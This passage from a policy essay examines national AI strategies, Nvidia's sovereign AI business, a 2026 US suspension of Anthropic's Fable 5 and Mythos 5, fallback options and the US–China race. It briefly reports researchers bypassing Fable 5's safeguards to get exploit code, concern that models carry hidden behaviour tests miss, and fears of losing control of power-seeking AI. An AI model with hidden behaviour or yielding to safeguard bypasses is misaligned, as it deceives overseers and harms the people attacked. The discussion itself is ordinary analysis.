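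The last of these debates overlaps with the language of a race, but the study covers AI in general and does not single out state-backed entrants, nor do two earlier studies it reviews. Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times and found growing worry about losing control of the technology alongside hopes for healthcare. Gilardi and colleagues examined the volume and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives, ranging from existential risk to enthusiasm for faster progress.

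AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) comes closer to the subject. Its essays survey the nationalist stories in several governments' AI policies and conclude that these policies have largely reinforced the idea that AI deserves public strategies and money. But the collection has no coded sample, so it can't show whether "third power" is more common than "alternative", or whether ministers use the language of a race more than journalists do.

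### Hogarth's predictions

Many of these ideas were already in *AI Nationalism* (2018), an essay the British technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote before any of the newcomers had a large language model. Hogarth predicted that machine learning would unsettle economies and armies so much that governments would have to intervene. He expected an accelerating arms race, in which states would support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. He used "arms race" mostly figuratively, for a contest in which the value of what a country creates depends partly on its strength relative to a rival.

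Clifford, in his newsletter *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, called Hogarth's essay a must-read and highlighted its idea of "AI client states", countries without strategic AI capabilities of their own. Hogarth had quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee's warning that such countries might have to depend economically on whichever power supplied their software. Seven years later, in his plan for the British government, Clifford divided the world into makers and takers. Hogarth became chair of the government's AI taskforce in 2023.

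Hogarth was right that governments would support domestic developers. In May 2018 South Korea had a $2.2 billion AI plan and wanted to be in the global "top four by 2022". Lee's budget for 2026 alone contained about $7 billion for AI, and the target was now the top three. But Hogarth also imagined Britain raising its AI spending from roughly £500 million spread over several years to something like its £45 billion defence budget. Britain still spends far less than that, and its Sovereign AI Fund started with £500 million.

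His forecast of protectionism fits the two leading powers better than the newcomers. He listed nine things a state could do for its AI industry, from paying for research to nationalising companies, and expected states to make more use of the forceful measures. Most newcomers have kept to the gentler ones. Switzerland pays for research, Britain buys shares and France is a customer. The most forceful restrictions have come from the United States, with its controls on chips and, briefly, on a model, and from China, with its draft controls on large models.

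Susan Aaronson's *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) distinguishes policies that advance domestic AI from policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, and calls only the second kind "AI nationalism". A grant to train a Korean model would not meet this definition, though a ban on a Chinese one probably would. Hogarth's broader use of the term makes the two kinds of policy look like stages of the same one, which helps explain why so many unthreatening projects appear in articles about an arms race.

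Hogarth's forecast about computing costs has proved only partly right. He reasoned that even the leading companies' computing bills, then in the hundreds of millions of dollars, were small compared with a government's budget, so Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory compete with the United States and China. A rich state can still afford one large training run. But CNAS judges that no national model built from scratch has reached the frontier, and a country that wants to stay there has to pay for new runs, experiments and staff every year.

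He also expected laboratories to publish less of their most important research, to keep it from malicious users. Leading American companies do keep their best models closed, but the newcomers have mostly published their models' weights. This has made it easier than he foresaw for countries without a national champion to take part.

Hogarth also wrongly predicted that Washington would bring no antitrust action against Google or Amazon, because it would want strong companies to counter China. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023.

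Hogarth thought nationalism was dangerous. He wanted AI to eventually become a global public good, run by an organisation like a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations, and he praised OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in that direction. OpenAI has since raised many billions of dollars from private investors. He also thought a defensive "AI patriotism" would be good for smaller countries in the short run, and he urged Britain to protect its AI companies. He was therefore recommending a policy he had also forecast, and as an investor in technology companies he may have stood to gain from it.

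### Nvidia's interest in sovereign AI

Huang's interest is far larger. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024, he told officials that every country needed its own AI infrastructure, for its economy and to protect its culture. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said, according to Sterling (2024), in *Nvidia CEO Huang says countries must build sovereign AI infrastructure*. When the United Arab Emirates' AI minister asked what he would do as the leader of a developing country, Huang advised building infrastructure and turning the country's language and data into its own large language model. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he said, according to Caulfield in *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on Nvidia's blog. By then he had met leaders in seven other countries within six months.

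In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company's sovereign AI business had more than tripled in a year to over $30 billion, and named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as leading customers. IANS's *AI infra race reshapes nations* puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the full financial year at $194 billion. If the two figures cover the same period, sovereign AI brought in about 15 percent of that revenue. In November Nvidia reported that sovereign revenue had more than tripled again, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*.

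By October 2026 Huang was also financing future customers. On a tour of Europe he announced stakes in four French start-ups and five British ones, and Basu puts Nvidia's investments in Europe at roughly $10 billion. Some investors worry about this circular flow of money, in which Nvidia helps to pay for its own sales. At the end of the tour Nvidia offered governments a complete "sovereign" package of its chips and open-weight models. Basu concludes that countries seeking independence may rely more than ever on one American company.

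Huang describes AI differently in Washington. In October 2025, while lobbying for looser limits on chip exports, he said he wanted President Trump to succeed "so America can win", according to The National's *Nvidia GTC* (2026). That goal is compatible with telling every other country to build its own AI, as long as they build it on American chips, but it is harder to reconcile with the independence he offers them.

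Nvidia has also edited its own blog post about the Dubai speech. The company still listed the post under its original title, "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI", in June 2026. By August the title was "Every Country Needs AI", and "AI adapted for each country" had replaced "sovereign AI" in the text. The reason is unclear. Nvidia's website still had a page on *Sovereign AI* that month, and the company used the term in Berlin in October. Its slogan in December was "own your own intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. Nvidia had reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NDTV Profit's *'Sorry About That': Jensen Huang Apologises At Nvidia GTC*. Nvidia's partners in developing its next open model include Mistral and Naver, which their own countries have treated as national champions.

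Huang plausibly gave governments a common vocabulary and encouraged them to answer worries about dependence by buying hardware, but ICTworks goes too far when it sums up its case against him with the phrase "The vendor wrote the policy". Governments had their own reasons, and some wanted national models before Nvidia had a sales category for the idea. Abu Dhabi had released Falcon 40B nine months before the Dubai speech, and the Emirati minister told Huang on stage that his country was already moving aggressively on language models.

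Huang may be right even though he has a financial interest. That interest is a reason to look for evidence from outside Nvidia, and some of that evidence supports him. The American controls on Claude Fable 5, which had nothing to do with Nvidia's sales, showed that a government can suddenly lose access to a foreign model.

His assurance about cost is easier to check, and whether it holds depends on what a country wants to build. He was roughly right about the price of a model like Latam-GPT or Apertus, although the Swiss engineers might dispute that building theirs was "not that hard". South Korea's attempt to approach the frontier is far more expensive, with a budget of $3.5 billion, most of it for Nvidia's chips.

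## The argument that a country needs its own model

Huang's advice that every country should build its own AI makes sense as a security policy only if depending on foreign models is dangerous and a domestic model reduces the danger. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. A foreign company or government can cut off a country's access to AI.
2. Losing that access would do serious harm.
3. A domestic model would be a usable substitute.
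4. Building one would remove the dependence.
5. No cheaper protection would do as well.

All five premises have to hold for the same use of AI. A government can't justify building a model by citing the danger to its power grid if the model is only good enough to translate letters. Governments also have two reasons to build a model that don't depend on these premises, which are to develop an industry and to serve the country's language and culture.

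### The June 2026 suspension

The United States settled the first premise in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

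The order was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. It applied to every country, to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

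Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, with China and Russia as examples. But the order applied equally to every foreigner, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

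The department's power to do this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that people who prompt Fable 5 receive its answers but never see the model's weights or source code. The department had long told companies that using software over the internet is not an export. It could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. However, its own rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of the source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

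On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls stayed in place for everyone else. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. His statement, printed in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, covers both models without exceptions, although S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial. The remaining limits on Mythos 5 probably came from Anthropic's restricted release, which the company was still widening in consultation with the government.

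The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of such risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

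Another such order is possible. Kessler warned that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. By October the administration had a framework for new models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

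American companies had cut off users of other services before. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost his American digital services when Washington sanctioned him. Suppliers can also restrict access without ending it. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former British official, points out that they already give some users slower service or smaller allowances than others. Access can also depend on a government's favour. The essay cites a report that the US treasury secretary used a visit to Japan to announce which Japanese banks would get Mythos.

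### What a cut-off would cost

The suspension is much weaker evidence that losing access does serious harm. The British MP Al Carns complained that British researchers had been studying Fable 5, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. But the model had been available for three days, and a hospital can normally do without a tool it is only piloting. Customers could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before.

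European politicians often cite the European Union's reliance on foreign countries for over 80 percent of its digital products and infrastructure. That figure covers all digital technology, so it is weak evidence about AI models in particular. Fortune (2026) gives it alongside a more relevant figure, the number of Anthropic's business customers, which is reportedly over 300,000. Even so, the French council, which argues strongly for European models, concedes in a footnote that the most advanced models do not yet necessarily bring large productivity gains.

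The harm from a cut-off would grow as organisations build AI into their work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for internal tools and autonomous agents that called the suspended models without anyone choosing them, because some software automatically adopts the newest version. A benefits office whose agents process every claim would suffer far more than one whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters. If the cut-off covered all American models, users also couldn't go back to Opus 4.8.

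In some work, even a small loss of quality matters. *Against Comparative Advantage* singles out national security and markets where a slight lead quickly grows. If attackers have the newest model and a power company's defenders have last year's, the attackers may find flaws that the defenders miss. For most public services in 2026, though, a cut-off as short and narrow as the one in June would have been only a nuisance.

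### Whether a domestic model could take over

Much public work consists of translating, summarising, answering routine questions and drafting letters, which doesn't obviously need a frontier model. In Switzerland, Apertus is good enough to translate Ticino's confidential documents. But even routine questions, such as those about opening hours, need correct answers, and Zurich's information service still relies mainly on an OpenAI model that answers more reliably.

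A fallback does not need to be as good as the service it replaces. If Zurich lost access to OpenAI, it could run Apertus with more human checking for a few weeks, or ask residents to telephone.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, questioned whether closing a gap of only a few percentage points would justify an all-out race. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that she would prefer Europe to build smaller, more efficient models. Most newcomers have been more than a few points behind. In August, for example, the best model left in South Korea's contest trailed Claude Opus 5 by 26 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Wachter's preference for smaller models still makes sense for work in which a gap that size makes little difference.

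If a domestic model is good enough for a task, an older or freely available foreign model usually is too, so losing access to frontier models would do little harm. A domestic model is least likely to be good enough for tasks where that loss would be serious, such as cyber defence. This weakens the argument that a country needs its own model. South Korea is trying to avoid the problem with a planned frontier programme that would pay for a much stronger model.

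*Against Comparative Advantage* makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. It recommends that "middle powers" such as Germany and Japan keep trying to get American frontier models but also build their own as a fallback for when access becomes severely limited, since a weaker model is still much better than none.

A fallback also needs preparation. Greenberg Traurig warns that before an organisation switches models, it may have to repeat its validation tests and check its rules on handling data. The fallback must have enough chips to handle the extra work. A national model that nobody uses in normal times would be hard to bring in at 90 minutes' notice, so a government that wants a fallback should use the model for some of its everyday work.

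### The suppliers behind a domestic model

A country that builds its own model still depends on foreign suppliers. Nvidia's chips are in 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and American companies appear in most of these projects at nearly every level, including servers and cloud software. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. It concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's exposure from one kind of American product to another.

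Vendors now sell products to customers who want independence in AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), examines the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and OpenAI. The brief found that these products give customers more control over where data stays and who runs the machines, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the seller.

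Nvidia's main product is a complete data centre, which can sometimes be running within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries. The buyer can own the equipment, but moving to chips from AMD or Intel would mean rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI adapts its models to a country's language and helps finance local data centres that run them. The country can't inspect or change the underlying model, and OpenAI can change its plans, as it did when it shelved its Stargate UK data-centre project.

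The cloud companies sell services with different degrees of separation from the American provider. At the lowest degree, the American company runs everything, but customers can keep their own encryption keys so that it can't read their data. In other arrangements, a local firm operates the American technology. The French company Thales, for example, majority-owns a cloud service built on Google's software. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this promise as an admission that the services are still subject to American law. The French council likewise warns that hosting an American service in France would not prevent a shutdown.

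Washington also tightened its control of chips in November 2026 with a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the rule expanded the licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, several of which have national model projects. If a large data centre outside the United States later starts serving Chinese companies, its owner must get an American licence, even for hardware it already owns.

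Some of these dependencies can do harm much faster than others. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. If Washington stopped selling chips to South Korea, the country's models would keep running on the GPUs already installed there. South Korea would struggle to train its next model and replace worn-out machines, but it would have months or years to respond. Owning a model therefore gives a country more time to respond, though much of that benefit disappears if the model runs on a cloud that an American company operates.

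### Cheaper protection

A government can buy time in other ways, and most of them cost much less than developing a model.

| Protection | What it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights stored on local machines | Withdrawal of any online service | The stored model gets old |
| Several suppliers | Failure of one company, or an order against it | American suppliers answer to the same government |
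| Contract that guarantees access | A supplier's own change of plan | The supplier must still obey its government |
| Disconnected copy of a closed model | Remote shutdown | Updates and repairs depend on the vendor |
| Model shared among countries | Withdrawal, and a lack of new versions | Governments must agree on money, chips and control |
| National model | Withdrawal, and a lack of new versions | One country pays for every new version |

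Stored open weights are the closest substitute for a national model. No foreign government can switch them off, and they run on the same kind of hardware that a national model would need. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that they may not be enough, because developers may stop publishing their best models, open models trail closed ones, and Chinese models might contain hidden behaviour that tests don't reveal.

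The worry about future releases is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a model already in storage. Nearly all national models trail the best open ones, so falling behind is a stronger objection to building a model than to storing one. Hidden behaviour is a good reason to keep Chinese models away from sensitive work, but a ministry can store an American, French or Swiss model instead.

Using several suppliers would have been enough in June, because the order covered two models from one company, but it would not protect against a wider policy. Mayer Brown reports that on the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, another American developer said it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. A government that buys from two American companies should therefore add a third supplier from outside the United States.

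A company can promise in a contract not to raise prices or withdraw a model without notice, but it can't promise to break its own country's law. A treaty with the United States would offer more assurance. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives the F-35 fighter programme as a precedent, in which allies' level of access depends on their investment and political closeness. Some people propose leverage instead, such as threatening to withhold the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. The essay argues that such a threat works only if the country making it can endure American retaliation, which few could.

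Local staff run disconnected clouds inside a secure building. The main customers are armed forces and intelligence agencies. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the separation is, but a disconnected cloud still protects a ministry better than a contract alone if the ministry needs a closed American model and can pay for its own installation.

Sharing a model would spread the cost. After the suspension, the German member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky urged countries such as Canada, India, Singapore and Australia to train frontier models together, according to Fierce Network's *U.S. Anthropic order throws a megaton of fuel on sovereign AI fire*. If five countries split the cost of a programme the size of South Korea's equally, each would pay about $700 million instead of $3.5 billion. They would also have to agree on where the chips go, who leads the work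 and who may use the model in a crisis. *Against Comparative Advantage* predicts that starting with national laboratories and linking them later would be simpler, but by then the governments would have paid separately for much of the same work.

For ordinary public services, running a tested open model on local machines and keeping a second supplier would probably protect a country about as well as building a national model, at a small fraction of the price. The security case for building one is stronger for a country that needs new models every year and doesn't trust the United States or China to keep supplying them. Even that country should seriously try a shared project first.

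### Britain's decision against BritGPT

The British government considered building its own model, nicknamed BritGPT, but decided against it. The former official who wrote *Against Comparative Advantage* joined the government as part of its Foundation Model Taskforce, chaired by Hogarth, and recalls that "we decided that BritGPT was not a good use of taxpayer money." This is one participant's account, and it doesn't explain how the taskforce weighed the costs.

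The suspension gave critics a reason to revisit the choice. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had put safety rules ahead of building competitive AI, Nolan reports. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's own AI capability the central question for its defence.

A BritGPT would probably not have helped much in June 2026. A model built in 2023 would have been several generations old by then, unless the government had kept paying for new versions. It would almost certainly have been weaker than Opus 4.8, which British users still had. The taskforce's decision looks sound as a judgement about replacing a frontier model, but it may have left Britain without a public team that had years of practice in training large models.

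### Steel and the case for learning by building

*Against Comparative Advantage* takes its title from a similar judgement that turned out badly. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to focus on machinery instead of iron and steel. The country had no iron ore reserves, little demand at home and a very efficient competitor nearby, Japan's Nippon Steel. The US Export-Import Bank then declined to lend to the planned steelmaker, POSCO.

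South Korea built the mill anyway. By 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world. In 1985 POSCO's production costs were below Nippon Steel's and two-thirds below US Steel's, and in 1986 it signed a joint venture to modernise a US Steel plant in California. The Bank admitted in 1991 that it had not expected South Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage, the set of things a country produces relatively cheaply.

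Economists call this the infant-industry argument. A new producer starts with high costs and becomes efficient only by producing, so a government may support it while it learns. Economists usually add the conditions that the producer must eventually manage without support and that the later gains must repay what the support cost. Neither condition concerns a foreign government cutting off supplies.

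POSCO shows that such a bet can succeed, but not how often. Judging the odds would also require a count of the state steel mills that never became competitive, which *Against Comparative Advantage* does not include.

Steel technology also moved more slowly than AI. Suppose a newcomer is d points behind on some measure of ability and improves by v points a year, while the leader improves by g. If v is greater than g, the newcomer catches up after

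t = d / (v − g)

years. On Epoch AI's capability index the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. A newcomer that starts 20 points behind and gains 18 points a year would need 20 / (18 − 14) = 5 years to catch up. If the leader stood still, it would need only 20 / 18, or about 13 months. A steelmaker in the 1970s was closer to the second case.

A steel mill can earn money for decades, while a model can fall well behind within a year. POSCO could also win customers by selling ordinary steel more cheaply, but a newcomer that sells a second-best model cheaply has to compete with Alibaba and other developers that give such models away.

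Rapid change helps newcomers in some ways, because leaders have less time to profit from each advance and much of their method soon becomes public. Motif's quick rise in South Korea is one example. The experience engineers gain from building a model also outlasts the model, as it did after Japan's Fifth Generation project. The French council argues that France loses talent because it has few frontier jobs outside Mistral and AMI Labs. The council also sees a chance to recruit foreign engineers affected by American restrictions.

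The industrial argument therefore supports paying for skilled teams more clearly than paying for any particular model, but it doesn't settle which skills to pay for. Today, the closest equivalent to the World Bank's advice would be to build AI products on other countries' models, and firms learn from that work too. A government that chooses to support model developers should decide in advance when they will have to cover their own costs. POSCO could learn from customers abroad whether its steel was good enough, but the developers of a model used only by ministries may never get that kind of feedback.

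### Language and culture

A country with a reliable American supplier and no hope of a profitable AI industry could still want a model that works well in its language. Large developers have little commercial reason to work on Lao or Romansh. Meinhardt and colleagues also describe governments' concern that foreign models reflect foreign values as well as foreign data. For example, a pupil who asks about a disputed border or a colonial war may get the account most common in English.

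This reason seldom requires a frontier model or one trained from scratch, because continued pretraining of an existing model is usually enough. A government can also collect good text and recordings in its language and offer them to every developer. Iceland gave OpenAI access to its data as part of a partnership to preserve Icelandic. That helps speakers who already use ChatGPT, but OpenAI still decides what to do with the data and how long to support the language.

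Frontier models may also learn smaller languages as a side effect of general progress. Even SK Telecom's A.X K1, a large model built for Korean, has no secure lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 in Korean. The case for public money is strongest for languages with few speakers and little written text, because foreign companies could take longest to support them. Many of their speakers live in countries that could never afford a frontier programme, but Latam-GPT's small budget suggests that these countries could afford to gather their own texts and adapt an open model.

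## Whether the competition is a race, and what another contestant adds

In a race, whoever comes second loses something they can't recover by finishing later. None of the sound reasons for building a national model requires a country to finish first. A Swiss fallback works equally well if Japan built one earlier, and a model that is good at Lao is no less useful when another model is good at Romansh.

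A contest is a race if the rivals can't all have the prize, they are really trying to get it, and the first to arrive gains an advantage that latecomers can't undo. The contest to land a person on the moon was a race because only one country could be first, both superpowers wanted to be, and a second landing a year later would have earned little of the glory.

An arms race differs from an ordinary race in that each side builds weapons because the other does, and what matters is who is stronger at a given moment. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe military AI this way, as a build-up of dangerous capabilities with no fixed end. One side could win permanently only by conquering the other, or by destroying its ability to do AI research and then monitoring it indefinitely.

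In market competition, rivals share the market and can win back customers they have lost. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 usage data from the programming tool Cursor, in which the leading model changed nearly every month. Arbel and Tokson add that AI products have few network effects, such as the one that keeps people on a social network because their friends are there. Catching up is different again, because a country can narrow its distance to the leader even after several others have done so.

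### Which contests meet the conditions

The competition among the leading American companies comes closest to a race. Several of them openly pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some expect superintelligence, far beyond human ability, to follow soon after. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in 2025 that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers.

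The companies want the same prize, but arriving first probably does not secure it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". By July 2026, China's Kimi K3 had nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The prediction could still come true if a later model speeds up AI research enough. So far, though, the companies have acted as if they were in a race, while the market has rewarded each leader only briefly.

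South Korea aims to reach 95 percent of the best systems' performance, so it is trying to catch up with whoever is ahead. Any number of countries could reach that target, and South Korea would lose nothing if Japan got there first, although speed still matters because the target keeps rising. Third place in the world is more like a race prize, since only one country can hold it. But France took it in October 2026 without damaging anything the Koreans had built, and South Korea can take it back. Even the domestic contest is a tournament rather than a race, because the ministry picks the highest scorers on set dates and gives no credit for finishing early.

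Apertus doesn't meet even the first condition. Its makers don't aim to compete with private frontier models, and they publish what others need to repeat their work, which would be foolish for a developer that had to arrive first. The Swiss team gains when AI Singapore builds on its work.

That leaves the United States and China, whose rivalry supplies most of the race language that newcomers borrow.

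### The argument that the race began as a fiction

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the two countries compete in AI but disputes the story that both are racing to superintelligence so that the winner can turn it into lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

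Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, examined the risks of describing AI development as a race. But they also thought this language reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and China announced ambitious goals. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 argument is therefore narrower than the word "fiction" suggests.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, dates the American alarm to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article repeats a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One of the officials later decided that this had been a sales pitch.

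China's actions since then are more important evidence. Its main national plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to put AI to use across industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths towards general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that spread through an economy without one country owning them. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state attempt at AGI would require.

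Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that AGI will need a body that can act on the physical world. If they are right, the American strategy of training ever larger language models will not lead to AGI.

All this is good evidence of declared policy but weaker evidence about secret plans, and Rendall and colleagues write only that China does not obviously behave like a racer "at any rate in public". However, a programme on the American scale would be hard to hide because it would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips. Ambition is easier to find among private companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, although Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion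 into OpenAI.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That became less true on 16 October 2026, when China published draft export controls on its largest models. A government that saw AI as merely the new electricity would have less reason to restrict exports of its best models. The argument that China sees AI mainly as an economic tool is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, although the draft doesn't show that Beijing is racing to superintelligence.

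### The case that the race is real

American officials have said they are racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and compares the contest to the space race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, finds similar views among company leaders. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

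But the officials don't agree on what winning means. Under President Biden, several advisers believed that AGI might come soon and give its first owner an irreversible lead. Transformer reports that this belief partly motivated the chip controls of October 2022. President Trump's adviser David Sacks instead said that the United States wins if the world runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Sacks's view makes the race a contest for market share, which favours selling chips abroad, while the Biden advisers' view favours withholding them. The Trump administration has since let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

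The export controls are nevertheless the best evidence that some American officials meant what they said. They cost American companies sales and strain relations with allies, which is hard to justify unless timing matters a great deal. They also gave Chinese officials reason to think a contest had begun, whatever their own plans were.

A real race also needs a decisive prize. Amadori and colleagues call the belief in one the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI systems first become able to do most AI research, so that progress no longer depends on human scientists. Whoever reaches this point first widens its lead. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge swarms of drones, or missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear attack. Finally, it easily neutralises its rivals or forces them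 to stop their own programmes. The doctrine also assumes that the owners of a superintelligence can control it.

The second step depends on how fast progress becomes. Suppose that two developers improve at the same exponential rate and that one stays four months behind the other. If ability (on some suitable measure) doubles every year, the leader is 2^(4/12), or about 1.26, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2⁴, or 16, times as capable. In either case the follower reaches the leader's present level in four months, so the leader has only that long to use its advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of racing, therefore argues that a lead of only months could be decisive.

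Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would become so fast. Returns on research usually diminish, and even an AI that improves its own software would still need chips, factories and electricity. They also think that leads are hard to keep. OpenAI revealed little about its first reasoning model, but other developers learned from its success that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines as technologies that do stay with their owners for decades. Those depend on factories and practical know-how, whereas much of AI spreads through papers, departing employees and the models' own answers.

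The military step is also uncertain. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that it could attack. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to match any American superintelligence soon after it appears, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

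Nobody can settle in advance whether such a system would give a decisive advantage, because nobody has built one. But two governments can race for that advantage even if it doesn't exist, as long as each believes in it or believes that the other side does.

### How a false story could become true

This possibility is central to the argument of Rendall and colleagues, who think China is probably not racing to superintelligence today but may feel compelled to start if the American story takes hold. The mechanism is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another. Washington restricts chip exports and speeds up its laboratories because it fears a Chinese lead. Beijing sees a rival that talks of dominance while limiting China's access to technology, and starts the crash programme that Washington feared. American officials can then point to the programme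 as proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson describe the same loop.

Such a race would carry three dangers, according to Rendall and colleagues. The first is that the United States could lose. The second is that the race could lead to war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to attack first, and because faster automation would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already disputed, is the most likely place for such a war to start. The third danger, which earlier arms races did not have, is that people could lose control of the systems they are racing to build.

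The paper is unusually fair about the second danger, conceding that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would then be unlikely to risk a nuclear war to prevent it. But the same disbelief would also lead them to neglect the third danger. On the third danger, the paper relies partly on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent of whom saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Such surveys are weak evidence about the future, but they show that the worry is common among people who know the technology.

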